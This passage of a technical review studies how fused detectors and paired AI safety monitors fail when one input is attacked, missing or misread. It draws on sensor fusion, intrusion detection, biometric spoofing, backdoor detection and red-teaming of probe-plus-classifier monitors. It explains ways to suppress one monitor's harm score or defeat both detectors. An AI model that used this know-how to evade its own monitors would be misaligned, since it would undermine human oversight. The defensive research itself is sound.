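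Kim and Ghosh consider only models trained on both sources together, but their equations can also be applied to late fusion, here the average of two separately trained models. If all three parts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the coefficients are again 1, 1 and 4, the best predictor is $z_1 + 4z_3$ from source 1 alone and $z_2 + 4z_3$ from source 2 alone. Their average is $0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2 + 4z_3$. Averaging always splits the shared weight evenly between the sources, but it gives the parts that only one source contains half their proper weight. The squared error is 0.5 on clean data and 4.75 when one source is noisy, compared with 0 and 5 for the jointly trained model with an even split.

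### Training for the worst single source

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which parts of the input are shared, so a developer can't set the split by hand. Kim and Ghosh's alternative is to train on the loss

$$\max_i \; \mathcal{L}\big(y, f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \epsilon_i, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the prediction error and $\epsilon_i$ is noise added to source $i$ alone. Training alternates between clean and corrupted examples. In each corrupted step, the algorithm adds noise to one source at a time, computes the loss for each case, and updates the model on whichever loss is largest.

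The experiments used AVOD, a network that locates cars from camera images and LIDAR readings, and the KITTI collection of driving scenes. The measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more cars with fewer false detections. On the easiest scenes, the original network scored 76.4 with clean inputs and 47.4 with heavy noise in the sensor whose failure did more damage. After training on the worst single source, it scored 71.7 under the same noise, compared with 61.5 after training with noise in both sensors at once. The new training also made the two sensors' failures about equally harmful, reducing the difference between their scores from 26.7 points to 3.7.

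The protection lowered average precision on clean inputs from 72.7 to 67.1 in scenes of moderate difficulty, but hardly changed it in the easiest scenes.

The original AVOD averages the two sensors' features position by position. Kim and Ghosh also tested replacing this average with a layer that learns which features to mix. Without any noise in training, this change raised the worst-sensor score on easy scenes from 47.4 to 62.0.

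All these networks are combined-feature classifiers, since even the original one averages features inside the network rather than the scores of two finished detectors. The experiment therefore doesn't compare early with late fusion. It also used the same type of noise in training and testing, so it shows how well training can prepare a network for a fault its developers expect.

An appendix extends the theory to attacks but doesn't test it with experiments. If an attacker can change each of source 1's numbers by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift in the score is $\varepsilon(|\beta_1| + |g_1|)$. With coefficients of 1, 1 and 4, this is $5\varepsilon$ if the model puts all the shared weight on source 1 and $3\varepsilon$ if it puts half there. Splitting the weight still helps, but even then the error grows steadily with the size of the attack.

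### One attacked source out of three

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, describe their work as the first experimental study of worst-case attacks on a single source. They tested fusion networks on three tasks, each with three sources. The EPIC-Kitchens task is to name the action in videos people filmed while cooking, using video frames, motion and sound. The KITTI task is to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera image and two depth maps, one from LIDAR and one from stereo cameras. The MOSI task is to judge whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive, using video, sound and text.

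The attacker knew everything about the model, including any defence, and could change one source. For images, the attack adjusted the pixels in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increased the model's error. It kept the total change to any pixel within 3% of the brightness range on EPIC-Kitchens and 6% on KITTI. For text, it replaced one word per sentence.

Each cell in the table gives performance on clean inputs and then under attack. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for cars, where they are average precision.

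| Design | Kitchen verbs, video attacked | Cars, camera attacked | Opinions, text attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features | 59.0 → 0.1 | 93.5 → 14.3 | 79.8 → 39.5 |
| Averaged separate models | 56.8 → 0.3 | 93.6 → 12.6 | 78.1 → 35.5 |
| Kim and Ghosh's layer, robust training | 61.2 → 22.3 | 71.4 → 4.0 | 79.1 → 58.1 |
| Gated fusion, robust training | 60.9 → 26.0 | 89.4 → 57.2 | 78.8 → 59.4 |
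| Yang and colleagues' network | 61.5 → 48.0 | 90.6 → 85.1 | 82.0 → 66.1 |
| Model told which source to drop | 55.8 | 90.4 | 69.8 |

The first two rows compare early fusion with a simple form of late fusion, and both failed. In the kitchen videos, both designs identified almost no verbs correctly when the frames were attacked, even though the motion and sound were intact and a model using only those two sources got 55.8% right. On the film reviews, where guessing would give 50%, both did worse than chance. Late fusion did slightly better when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer rather than any error. In that test on the kitchen videos, it identified 23.9% of verbs correctly, compared with 15.9% for early fusion.

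For the kitchen videos and film reviews, Yang and colleagues averaged logits, which have no lower limit, so one attacked source can outweigh two intact ones. Suppose the two intact sources each favour the correct verb over its nearest rival by 3 logits, and the attacked source favours the rival by 10. The average then favours the rival by 1.3. Because each source's contribution to a sum depends only on its own input, the attacker doesn't need to know what the other sources contain. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by preparing attacks against a classifier that reads only the video frames and applying them to the fused models, which got 2.3% of verbs right with averaging and 1.3% with joined features.

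*Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on how large a change a late-fusion system with two sources can withstand. The bound depends on each source's weight, on how clearly it favours the correct answer, and on how quickly that preference can change with the input. The reasoning is simplest if only source 1 comes under attack. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the sources' margins in favour of the correct answer, $w_1$ and $w_2$ their weights, and $\tau_1$ the most that $m_1$ can change per unit of change in source 1's input. The decision is then safe from any change smaller than

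$$\frac{w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2}{w_1 \tau_1}$$

With equal weights, margins of 3 and $\tau_1 = 100$, this distance is 0.06, compared with 0.03 for source 1 alone. An equally confident second source only doubles the size of attack the system is sure to survive. If small changes to an input can change its logits a lot, the doubling may make little difference.

A floor under each source's logits, like the one in the worked example with two monitors, would limit this damage, as would a majority vote among the three models' first choices. Yang and colleagues didn't test either method, or an OR rule, which has no obvious equivalent when a system has to choose one of 126 verbs. Their results are therefore evidence against plain averaging of logits and ordinary combined-feature classifiers, but not against every form of late fusion.

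### Finding the source that doesn't fit

Yang and colleagues' own design adds a small network that compares the features of the three sources. It outputs the probability that each source has been tampered with and the probability that none has. The system also contains four small fusion networks. Three each leave out a different source, and the fourth uses all three sources. The four probabilities set how much each fusion network contributes, so if the comparison indicates that the video was tampered with, most of the weight goes to the network that ignores the video.

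Yang and colleagues trained these parts by attacking each source in turn. They left the feature-extraction networks unchanged, which kept performance on clean inputs close to that of the ordinary models. On the kitchen videos, the design under attack came within about 8 percentage points of the model that was told which source to drop. The gap was smaller on the other two tasks.

The comparison worked best where the sources were redundant. On KITTI it correctly identified the attacked source in 94% to 98% of cases, since all three inputs show the same street and an altered one doesn't match the others. In the kitchen videos it identified an attack on the frames in 73% of cases and recognised untouched clips only 67% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Sound and video often carry different information in a kitchen. For example, the camera may show someone chopping while the microphone picks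 up a running tap. Such sources can disagree without any attack, which makes a real attack harder to spot.

Sources that carry different information add more when they all work, but they are less useful for checking one another. Anyone choosing two or more monitors therefore has to trade one benefit against the other.

The comparison network was less effective on all three tasks when Yang and colleagues gave it the separate models' logits instead of their features. On the kitchen video, it identified attacks in only 55% of cases, and verb accuracy under attack fell from 48.0% to 38.7%. Nobody has shown here that the same holds for safety monitors, but if it does, a system that receives only two scores would be worse at detecting a fault than one that can also compare the monitors' features. A developer could keep the monitors separate and still train such a check on their features.

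The repair can't be applied directly to two sources. With three sources, the altered one can be identified because the two intact ones agree, but a mismatch between two sources, such as a pair of monitors, doesn't show which one is at fault. Yang and colleagues limit their method to three or more sources. Averaging probably also fails with two sources, because an attacked source has only one intact source to outweigh.

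### Later attacks on one source

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) tested two sources, both images made from the same 15 days of gold trading. One was a chart of prices and volumes, and the other was a grid of technical indicators. A network predicted whether the price would rise or fall the next day. Ma scored the predictions with a correlation that is 1 if all are right, 0 for guessing and −1 if all are wrong.

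In one design, a small network read the price chart and the indicator picture stacked together. In the other, each picture had its own branch and the system merged the results later. With clean inputs, the stacked design scored 0.09 and the two-branch design scored 0.12. The two-branch design held up better when either picture was attacked. Changing each pixel of the indicator picture by at most 1/255 of the brightness range lowered the stacked design's score to −0.09 and the two-branch design's to 0.08. An attack on the price chart lowered the scores to −0.10 and −0.03.

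The advantage depended on the network. With ResNet-18, a larger network pretrained on photographs, the two-branch design fell from 0.10 to −1.00 when Ma attacked the indicators. It got essentially every prediction wrong, even though Ma had not altered the other picture.

This is weak evidence about safety monitors. Even the clean scores are close to guessing, and they cover only days on which the price moved by at least 0.6%, which a trader couldn't know in advance. The two-branch design, which Ma calls late fusion, is still a combined-feature classifier, because a single final layer takes the joined features of both branches and is trained jointly with them. It does keep the sources more separate than the stacked version. The experiment suggests that such separation can help, but it doesn't test combining the scores of two finished detectors.

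Sources can also differ in how easy they are to attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, applied the same attacks to one source at a time, altering the features inside a network instead of the raw inputs, and found that the damage varied considerably between sources. They estimate a source's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient, which measures how quickly the error grows as those features change. An attacker can use this estimate to target the weakest source.

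The developer can also penalise these gradients during training, as Zhang and colleagues do, so that the network relies less on whichever source is most sensitive. They report gains in robustness of 11% to 22% on three datasets. The idea is close to Kim and Ghosh's. In the linear model, the prediction's squared gradient with respect to source 1 is $\beta_1^2 + g_1^2$, which is again 5 for the even split and 17 for the other, so a penalty on large gradients would favour the even split.

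### When one source is missing

A missing source should be the easiest failure to handle, because the system can detect that the input is absent. For example, the server that runs a text classifier might stop responding. With late fusion, the developer can use the remaining monitor's score with a threshold set for that monitor alone. A combined-feature classifier still expects both inputs, so the developer has to fill in the missing one with a placeholder, such as zeros.

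Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, measured how well that works. They trained nine designs, including the vision-language model BLIP-2, on pairs of text and images. They tested each design on three datasets, first with the images and then without them. For comparison, they trained versions of the same designs on text alone. In 26 of the 27 combinations of design and dataset, the jointly trained model without images did worse than the text-only model. Both models received the same text, so joint training had made the model worse at using text alone.

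Removing the images lowered F1, a score out of 100 that balances recall against the share of alarms that are correct, by an average of 4.7 points, with losses ranging from 0.1 to 20.3 points. The loss was generally larger in designs with cross-attention, where text and image features adjust each other inside the network, than in designs that keep the two more separate. Sui and colleagues also compared corresponding layers of the joint and text-only models. The loss tended to be larger when a layer's main input directions had rotated more during joint training. The correlation was 0.91 across the 27 combinations, though this doesn't prove that the rotation causes the loss.

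Their repair rotates one layer of the finished model back towards its text-only counterpart. On SNLI-VE, a dataset that asks whether a sentence follows from a picture, it recovered 8.1 points of F1 for the cross-attention design, which had lost 20.3, but only 0.01 points for BLIP-2. Training the model from the start on examples with and without images was simpler and did better on both, recovering 13.6 points for the cross-attention design and 4.4 for BLIP-2. It lowered scores by about one point or less when both sources were present. A developer who can retrain a combined-feature classifier should therefore include examples with each source missing. Retraining isn't the only option. *Buffer replay enhances the robustness of multimodal learning under missing-modality* (2025) reports that its method outperformed earlier ones using models trained only on complete pairs of text and images.

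A missing source can also worsen calibration. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) removed images from 2,017 illustrated science questions and tested LLaVA, another vision-language model, on them. As the share of missing images rose, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48.6%. The model also became more overconfident, which widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 0.31 to 0.38. A threshold set with both sources present may therefore be wrong when one is missing, even if the remaining source still separates the cases well.

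A developer also cannot rely on the model to report the problem. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked vision-language models whether their input was sufficient, then restored the missing text or image. Restoring it changed the answer on a median of up to 70.1% of inputs per task. The models rarely predicted this, although they were often right when they did call their input insufficient. The surrounding system should therefore check for missing inputs itself.

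### Weighting sources by their estimated quality

A noisy or attacked source is harder to handle than a missing one because it still produces a score. Many designs therefore estimate each source's reliability on every example and weight the source by that estimate. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proves that in one such design, which combines normal distributions, the effect of changing a source's estimate shrinks to zero as the source's weight does. But the proof doesn't assume that learned weights detect corruption, so its practical value depends on how the weights are set.

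The weight given to each source could come from its past performance. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) considers late fusion well suited to judging each source's credibility because every source makes its own prediction. It also points out that fixed weights learned from a training set can't adapt when reliability varies with the input. For instance, a text classifier that is accurate in English and poor in Bangla would get the same weight in both languages.

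Another common choice is the source's own confidence. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) uses the weight

$$r = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log C}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the source's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and $C$ is the number of classes. The weight is 1 for a completely certain prediction and 0 if all classes look equally likely. This reduces the influence of a source that becomes vague when its input is blurred, but it can backfire if the source is confidently wrong. Suppose an attacked safety monitor gives a harmful reply a 0.1% probability of harm and a healthy one gives it 90%. Their weights would be 0.99 and 0.53. The weighted average of their logits would be −3.7, compared with −2.4 for a plain average, so the weighting would help the attacker. Because harm is rare, a monitor that has stopped detecting it may also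 look very confident that everything is harmless.

*General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) finds that estimates of input damage based on a model's predictions or features are often inaccurate when noise is very weak or very severe. Its method instead trains a separate network on inputs with known amounts of added noise, so that it can estimate the noise level more directly. However, the developer has to know what kind of noise to add.

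In *When Does Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Matter?*, Moon, Pillai and Campbell (2026) tested whether estimates of signal quality affect decisions. They trained separate classifiers to recognise stress from speech, facial video and physiological signals, then averaged the classifiers' probabilities with weights based on signal quality, so that blurred video or clipped audio counted for less. After training, they shuffled the quality scores among the test examples and left everything else unchanged. If the scores had been directing weight to the right source, shuffling them should have made the results worse.

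Weighting the classifiers by their quality scores made no measurable difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, changed by about 0.01 or less. Better weights could have helped a great deal, since choosing the best classifier for each example would have raised balanced accuracy by about 0.36. That figure is optimistic because choosing this way requires knowing the correct answers, and two of the three classifiers were slightly worse than guessing. Still, the quality scores had almost no correlation with whether a classifier was right, and Moon and colleagues found much the same on a second dataset with stronger classifiers.

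The weighting worked once it had useful information. When Moon and colleagues corrupted some inputs and supplied quality scores that tracked the corruption, shuffling those scores lowered balanced accuracy by 0.07. Shuffling scores that tracked whether each classifier was correct lowered it by 0.35. Quality weighting therefore needs an estimate of whether each classifier is correct, which is different from whether its signal is clean.

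An attacker can make a source's reliability harder to estimate. In gated fusion, a learned gate uses the sources' features to control how much of each to let through. Yang and colleagues trained such a gate on attacked examples. The gated model still got 56.9% of verbs right when they designed attacks on the kitchen videos to fool a video-only classifier, but accuracy fell to 26.0% when they designed the attack against the whole model, including the gate. A developer who adds a reliability estimate to a pair of safety monitors should therefore test it against attacks designed to fool both the estimate and the monitor.

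## Security and content detectors that lose one input

Detectors of malicious traffic, forged identities and hateful images resemble safety monitors more than sensor systems do, because they look for harmful cases and people try to evade them. None of the detectors in this section monitors a language model for harm, so their results apply to safety monitors only by analogy.

Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An made the most direct comparison in *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026). They tested single sources, early fusion and two kinds of late fusion on the same data, then attacked the sources.

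### Malicious traffic in encrypted connections

An attacker who has taken over a computer usually needs a channel for sending it commands. Most of these channels are now encrypted, so a detector has to judge the connection without reading the messages. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues used 62 network recordings of real incidents involving Cobalt Strike, a program that attackers use to control compromised machines. The recordings contain 17,577 encrypted flows (connections between two computers), of which 55% are malicious.

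Each flow has two sets of features, or views. The behaviour view has 67 features, such as packet sizes and how regularly one computer contacts the other. The handshake view has 16, which describe the settings and certificate the computers exchange when they connect. The researchers trained two types of decision-tree model on each view and on both joined together. For late fusion, they either averaged the probabilities of four models or stacked the models with a logistic regression.

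They divided the recordings into five folds and tested on each fold with models trained on the other four, so no recording was split between the training and test data. Keeping the test data separate mattered more than the choice of design. When they deliberately calculated the frequency of each handshake value from all the recordings, instead of only the training ones, F1 for the handshake view rose by 0.28.

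The table gives each design's F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, with its standard deviation across the folds. Where there were two models, it shows the better one.

| Design | F1 | Spread across folds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour view alone | 0.856 | 0.131 | 0.877 |
| Handshake view alone | 0.829 | 0.183 | 0.869 |
| Combined features | 0.859 | 0.131 | 0.868 |
| Late averaging | 0.878 | 0.140 | 0.883 |
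| Stacking | 0.781 | 0.123 | 0.846 |
| Flagging every flow | 0.711 | 0.030 | 0.500 |

Late averaging beat the best single view by 0.022, while combining the features gained only 0.003 and stacking did worse than either view's best model. These differences are small compared with the variation between folds. F1 for the behaviour view alone ranged from 0.604 to 0.965, with the lowest value in a fold where a single recording supplied 45% of the flows, none of them labelled malicious. With only five folds, no difference, however large, could have been significant under the statistical test that Nguyen-Huu and colleagues used. The designs might therefore rank differently on different recordings.

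Flagging every flow has an F1 of 0.711 only because most of the flows are malicious. Flows between the same two machines share a label and some features, so the 17,577 flows amount to 2,132 separate cases, of which 4.2% are malicious. If each case were counted once, flagging everything would have an F1 of about 0.08.

Improving an input helped more than changing how the inputs were combined. Adding nine features about the regularity of contacts raised one behaviour model's F1 from 0.747 to 0.856, about five times the gain from late averaging, but raised the other behaviour model's F1 by only 0.013.

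### A strict limit on false alarms

The F1 scores reflect far more false alarms than a real network could tolerate. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues limited the false positive rate to 1%, the combined-feature classifier caught 13.2% of malicious flows, while late averaging caught none despite its higher F1 and AUROC.

The researchers don't explain the zero, but a small number of flows could have been enough to cause it. The data include 7,889 flows labelled harmless, so a 1% limit allows about 79 false alarms. If late averaging scored 79 of these flows above every malicious one, it would use up the allowance before catching anything. The recording that lowered F1 in one fold contains 1,626 flows labelled harmless, which would be more than enough to do this. Some of the high-scoring flows might even be malicious, because the researchers labelled a flow malicious only if it went to a published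 address, and attackers can also use unpublished addresses.

The difference between 13.2% and zero is therefore weak evidence for early fusion in general. It does confirm that AUROC can be a poor guide to performance at a low false positive rate, and F1 was no better here. Neither design was good enough to block traffic by itself. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues recommend using such a classifier to select traffic for further checks, as in the first stage of a cascade.

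### Errors that both views share

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues calculated the limit on what any combination could gain by scoring a hypothetical combiner that is right whenever at least one of its models is right. This combiner scored 0.887. Late averaging scored 0.878, so it was already close to the limit.

Both models in a pair were wrong on 2,545 to 2,922 flows, or 14% to 17% of the data, depending on the pair. No rule that chooses between their verdicts can correct those errors.

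The researchers also measured the overlap with the Q-statistic, which is 0 if two models' errors are independent and approaches 1 as they coincide. It was 0.983 for the two strongest models, so the odds of one getting a flow wrong were more than 100 times higher when the other got it wrong than when the other got it right.

The models' errors may be less independent than a developer might expect from two views that describe different aspects of a connection, because they learned from the same recordings and an unfamiliar type of attack could be new to both. Wrong labels can also make the models appear to share errors, since both count as wrong when they correctly recognise an attack labelled harmless. Up to 11.2% of the flows come from addresses labelled harmless that are close to a known malicious address, but neighbouring addresses are often unrelated.

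### Replacing malicious feature values with harmless ones

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues then simulated attacks by replacing feature values of malicious flows with values from harmless ones, without retraining the models. This resembles the case of the blind monitor in the worked example.

When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues replaced the behaviour features, F1 for the behaviour view fell from 0.856 to 0.077. Replacing the handshake features caused a similar drop in the handshake view, and neither view was affected by changes to the other. The fused design kept some of its ability when only one view was attacked, but the researchers don't say how much, so we can't tell from their results whether early or late fusion copes better with the loss of one input.

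When they replaced features in both views, the score of every design they tested fell to about 0.07. By their count, fusion raises the number of features an attacker has to change from 15 to 54. They conclude that fusion makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. The simulation assumes that the attacker imitates harmless traffic perfectly, which makes the attacks stronger than most real ones. But it leaves out attackers who study a particular detector to find values that fool it.

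As with Kim and Ghosh's linear models, results on clean data said little about how the designs would rank under attack.

### Identity checks with one forged trait

Biometrics researchers studied the failure of one input much earlier. A system that verifies identity from a face and a fingerprint scores how well each matches the stored record, combines the two scores and accepts the person if the result is high enough. A forged fingerprint raises one score without affecting the other. The equivalent attack on safety monitors lowers one monitor's harm score.

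Forging one trait can be enough to get past a system that combines several biometric traits, although many people had assumed that an impostor would have to forge them all. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, 2009) simulated a perfect forgery by giving the attacked trait scores typical of the genuine person. The share of impostors accepted rose sharply with two standard methods of combining scores, a weighted sum and the likelihood ratio rule.

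Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, tested how good a forged face or fingerprint had to be to fool a system that combines both. Using real scores from 517 people, they gradually moved the forged trait's scores from those of an impostor towards those of the genuine person. One system accepted 1% of impostors when there was no attack, but more than half once the forged fingerprint's scores had moved just over 15% of the way.

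Forged faces did less damage than forged fingerprints, though they too could push false acceptance above 10%. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to the fingerprint scores separating genuine users from impostors more clearly, which led the likelihood ratio rule to rely on them more. A system that combines an accurate monitor with a weaker one in the theoretically best way will likewise suffer most if the accurate one fails.

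*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found in a simulation that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single ones.

Later work with real forgeries partly corrected the assumption that forgeries are perfect. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) report in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* that forged traits usually score between impostors and genuine users. Assuming a perfect forgery therefore tends to exaggerate the danger, and a rule designed on that assumption may sacrifice too much accuracy.

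Biggio and colleagues tested ten fusion rules on recent collections of forged faces and fingerprints. They set each rule's threshold to reject 2% of genuine users, equivalent to a 2% false positive rate for a safety monitor. The table gives the percentage of impostors that each of eight rules accepted.

| Fusion rule | No forgery | Forged fingerprint | Forged face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.0 | 23.2 | 15.3 |
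| Product of scores | 0.0 | 23.4 | 4.9 |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.8 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 | 3.1 |
| Likelihood ratio, designed for perfect forgeries | 0.4 | 49.8 | 4.0 |
| Likelihood ratio, designed for realistic forgeries | 0.1 | 31.9 | 3.3 |
| Stacking | 0.0 | 42.0 | 5.5 |
| Stacking, trained on simulated forgeries | 0.0 | 17.9 | 19.1 |

When the scores were added together, the system accepted almost no impostors unless they had forged one trait, in which case it accepted 15% to 23% of them. The likelihood ratio designed for perfect forgeries did worse than the ordinary one against both kinds of real forgery. Designing the ratio for more realistic forgeries reduced false acceptance from 37.8% to 31.9% for fingerprints and left it almost unchanged for faces.

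Training the stacking model on simulated forgeries more than halved its errors on forged fingerprints but more than tripled them on forged faces. These figures are averages over 25 runs that varied widely. The standard deviation for this model on forged faces was 29.5 percentage points.

Taking the lower of the two scores is equivalent to the OR rule for safety monitors, because a low score from either trait is enough to reject someone. The OR rule lost the least in the worked example when one monitor was attacked, but here it did worst against forged fingerprints, probably because it compared both scores with the same threshold. If genuine fingerprints sometimes score low, the threshold must be low enough to accept them, and many impostors' face scores will then pass it too. The two monitors in the worked example were equally accurate and on the same scale, so a shared threshold suited both.

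The biometric results are probably optimistic because Biggio and colleagues paired faces and fingerprints from different people at random. This removed any correlation between the two scores among genuine users and among impostors. The scores of two safety monitors that read the same exchange would still be correlated.

### Machine-written text that someone has disguised

Detectors of machine-written text face attacks that change the input to both sources at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, built a detector from a small language model with half a billion parameters. Its statistical branch uses the probability the model gives each token, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Its semantic branch uses the model's activations, much like a probe. They trained the two branches together, so the system is a combined-feature classifier.

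One detector of machine-written text combines a statistical branch with a semantic one. It was tested on 16,000 pairs of human and machine-written texts, using 36 ways of disguising machine authorship, in eight categories. The training data contained none of these disguises. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average AUROC was 74.6 for the statistical branch alone, 74.9 for the semantic branch alone, and 78.8 when their features were joined.

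The branches had different strengths. For example, the semantic branch scored 71 on texts that had been translated several times, compared with 64 for the statistical branch. On texts with altered characters, the statistical branch scored 65.5 and the semantic branch 60. The joined classifier beat the stronger branch in all eight categories, though sometimes by less than a point. Always picking the better branch for each category would have averaged 77.0, slightly less than the joined classifier.

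A further change raised the average to 83.4. Li and colleagues call it a fusion mechanism, but it adjusts the statistical branch before the two branches are joined. It multiplies that branch's local features by

$$1 + \sigma(W s)$$

where $s$ contains two measures of how predictable the whole text is, $W$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplier is always between 1 and 2, so it can strengthen local evidence but never remove it. Without the added 1, the multiplier could fall to zero, and the average was only 79.7.

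Li and colleagues argue that if a multiplier can reach zero, an attacker could exploit it by making the whole text look more predictable. The same concern applies to the learned gates in sensor fusion. The paper's fix, like the floor under a monitor's score, limits how far one signal can suppress another. Li and colleagues used the same random seed in every experiment, so differences of a point or so between designs may be due to chance. They also didn't test averaging the scores of two separately trained branches, so the results don't show whether early fusion was necessary.

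To make the branches less redundant, training penalised similarity between their features. The average squared similarity fell from 0.358 to 0.018, about as low as for random vectors. The paper describes the branches as effectively independent, but dissimilar features don't guarantee independent errors.

Even the full detector caught only 57.7% of disguised machine-written texts at a 5% false positive rate, a rate much higher than is acceptable for most safety monitors.

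### Memes with missing or misread text

Whether a meme is harmful often depends on both its picture and the words printed on it. A detector needs software to read those words, and that software is unreliable. Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, tested three such programs on memes about politics and COVID-19, and the best had a word error rate of 52%.

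They compared two ways of combining the text with the picture. The first, early fusion, joins numerical representations of both and feeds the result to a classifier. The second passes the text and the picture through the same small network one at a time and adds the two sets of logits, or uses the picture's logits alone if the text is missing. This is close to late fusion because it combines the sources only as scores, although a single network produces both sets.

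The table shows F1 out of 100 for recognising harmful COVID-19 memes as fewer of the test memes came with text.

| Share of memes with text | 100% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features | 80.8 | 66.8 | 56.3 | 17.3 |
| Separate logits, added | 78.7 | 71.7 | 68.1 | 61.0 |

Keeping the sources separate lowered the score by about two points when every meme had text, but raised it by more than 43 points when only 10% of the memes did.

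The figures suggest that the early-fusion classifier treated nearly every meme without text as harmless. Suppose it flagged none of them and kept a precision and recall of 0.808 on the rest. If a fraction $a$ of memes have text, F1 would then be

$$100 \times \frac{2 \times 0.808\,a}{1 + a}$$

This gives 67, 54 and 15 when 70%, 50% and 10% of memes have text, close to the measured 66.8, 56.3 and 17.3. A safety monitor that failed like this would let harmful exchanges through without a visible error.

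The loss is much larger than the average of 4.7 points that Sui and colleagues measured when they removed images from jointly trained models. Which input is missing probably explains much of the difference, because memes depend heavily on their words. How the system represents missing text could also matter. Breiteneder and colleagues didn't test an early-fusion model trained on examples with missing text, which was the simplest effective remedy in Sui and colleagues' experiments.

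Misread text hurt performance less than missing text. On a harder task with three levels of harm, Breiteneder and colleagues replaced the correct words with the output of the most accurate text-recognition program. F1 fell from 52.1 to 40.8 for MOMENTA, an earlier detector that mixes text and image features inside the network. Their own design, which handles text and images separately, fell only from 54.2 to 50.0, even though it received no signal that the words were wrong.

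### When one of two signals goes silent

An attacker who can alter a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines two methods of finding the altered images. Both use the trained model's activations and examine all the images with the same label together.

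The spectral method ranks images by how far they lie from the average along the main direction in which the activations vary. The clustering method splits the images into two groups and flags the smaller group, provided it contains no more than 35% of the images. For each image, the fused score is

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,f$$

where $r$ is the image's rank from 0 to 1 and $f$ is 1 if the clustering method flags it and 0 otherwise.

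Fusion often improved on the spectral method. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it raised AUROC from 0.811 to 0.963 when 5% of the training images were altered. On chest X-rays with 10% altered, it raised AUROC from 0.894 to 0.996. In the one run for which Tamang compares clustering with an AND rule, clustering found every altered image with no false alarms, while the AND rule found only 61.7%.

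When Tamang altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, the clustering method flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs. Because $f$ was zero for every image, the fused score was half the spectral rank and ranked the images in the same order. The AUROC was therefore 0.545 with or without fusion, although the backdoor worked on 97% of test images.

A monitor that always gives the same score harms the ranking less than the blind monitor in the worked example, whose random scores interfere with the healthy monitor's. But a constant score can still make an existing alarm threshold unsuitable. Tamang's fused score normally goes up to 1, but it can't exceed 0.5 when clustering flags nothing. If a developer had set the threshold at 0.6 while both methods worked, the system would then raise no alarms, however well the spectral method performed. A log of each monitor's alarms could reveal this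 problem, which AUROC can't detect.

The spectral method also failed in these runs, so fusion had no useful signal to rely on. Half of the images with the attacker's chosen label were altered, and Tamang suggests that the clustering method flagged nothing because neither group was below its 35% limit. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral method's failure, but it may have the same cause. If altered and normal images form two groups of equal size, both groups are equally far from the overall average, so distance from it can't separate them. In that case, a single change in the attack defeated both methods because both rely on altered images being a minority.

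## Combining activation probes with text classifiers on fixed test sets

Most experiments on combined language-model monitors use a fixed test set of prompts or exchanges collected beforehand. Such a test can show how much a probe and a text classifier add to each other while both work, but it shows less about failure because the attackers had no chance to adapt to the pair.

### Anthropic's ensemble experiment

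In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested three monitors alone and in pairs. One was a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were text classifiers that read the whole exchange. The small classifier was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one was about a third as large.

The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed exchanges to the classifiers' training data. A language model graded the harmful detail in each reply, and an attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the monitor never flagged it. The threshold for each monitor and each pair was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so all the designs had about the same false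 positive rate.

The probe gives a verdict at every token, although each training exchange has only one label. This is awkward when a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent sentences, because ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over 16 tokens and then weight the training error at token $t$ by

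$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged logit. In a harmful exchange, most of the weight falls on the tokens that look most harmful, so the probe can treat the opening as innocent at little cost. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty.

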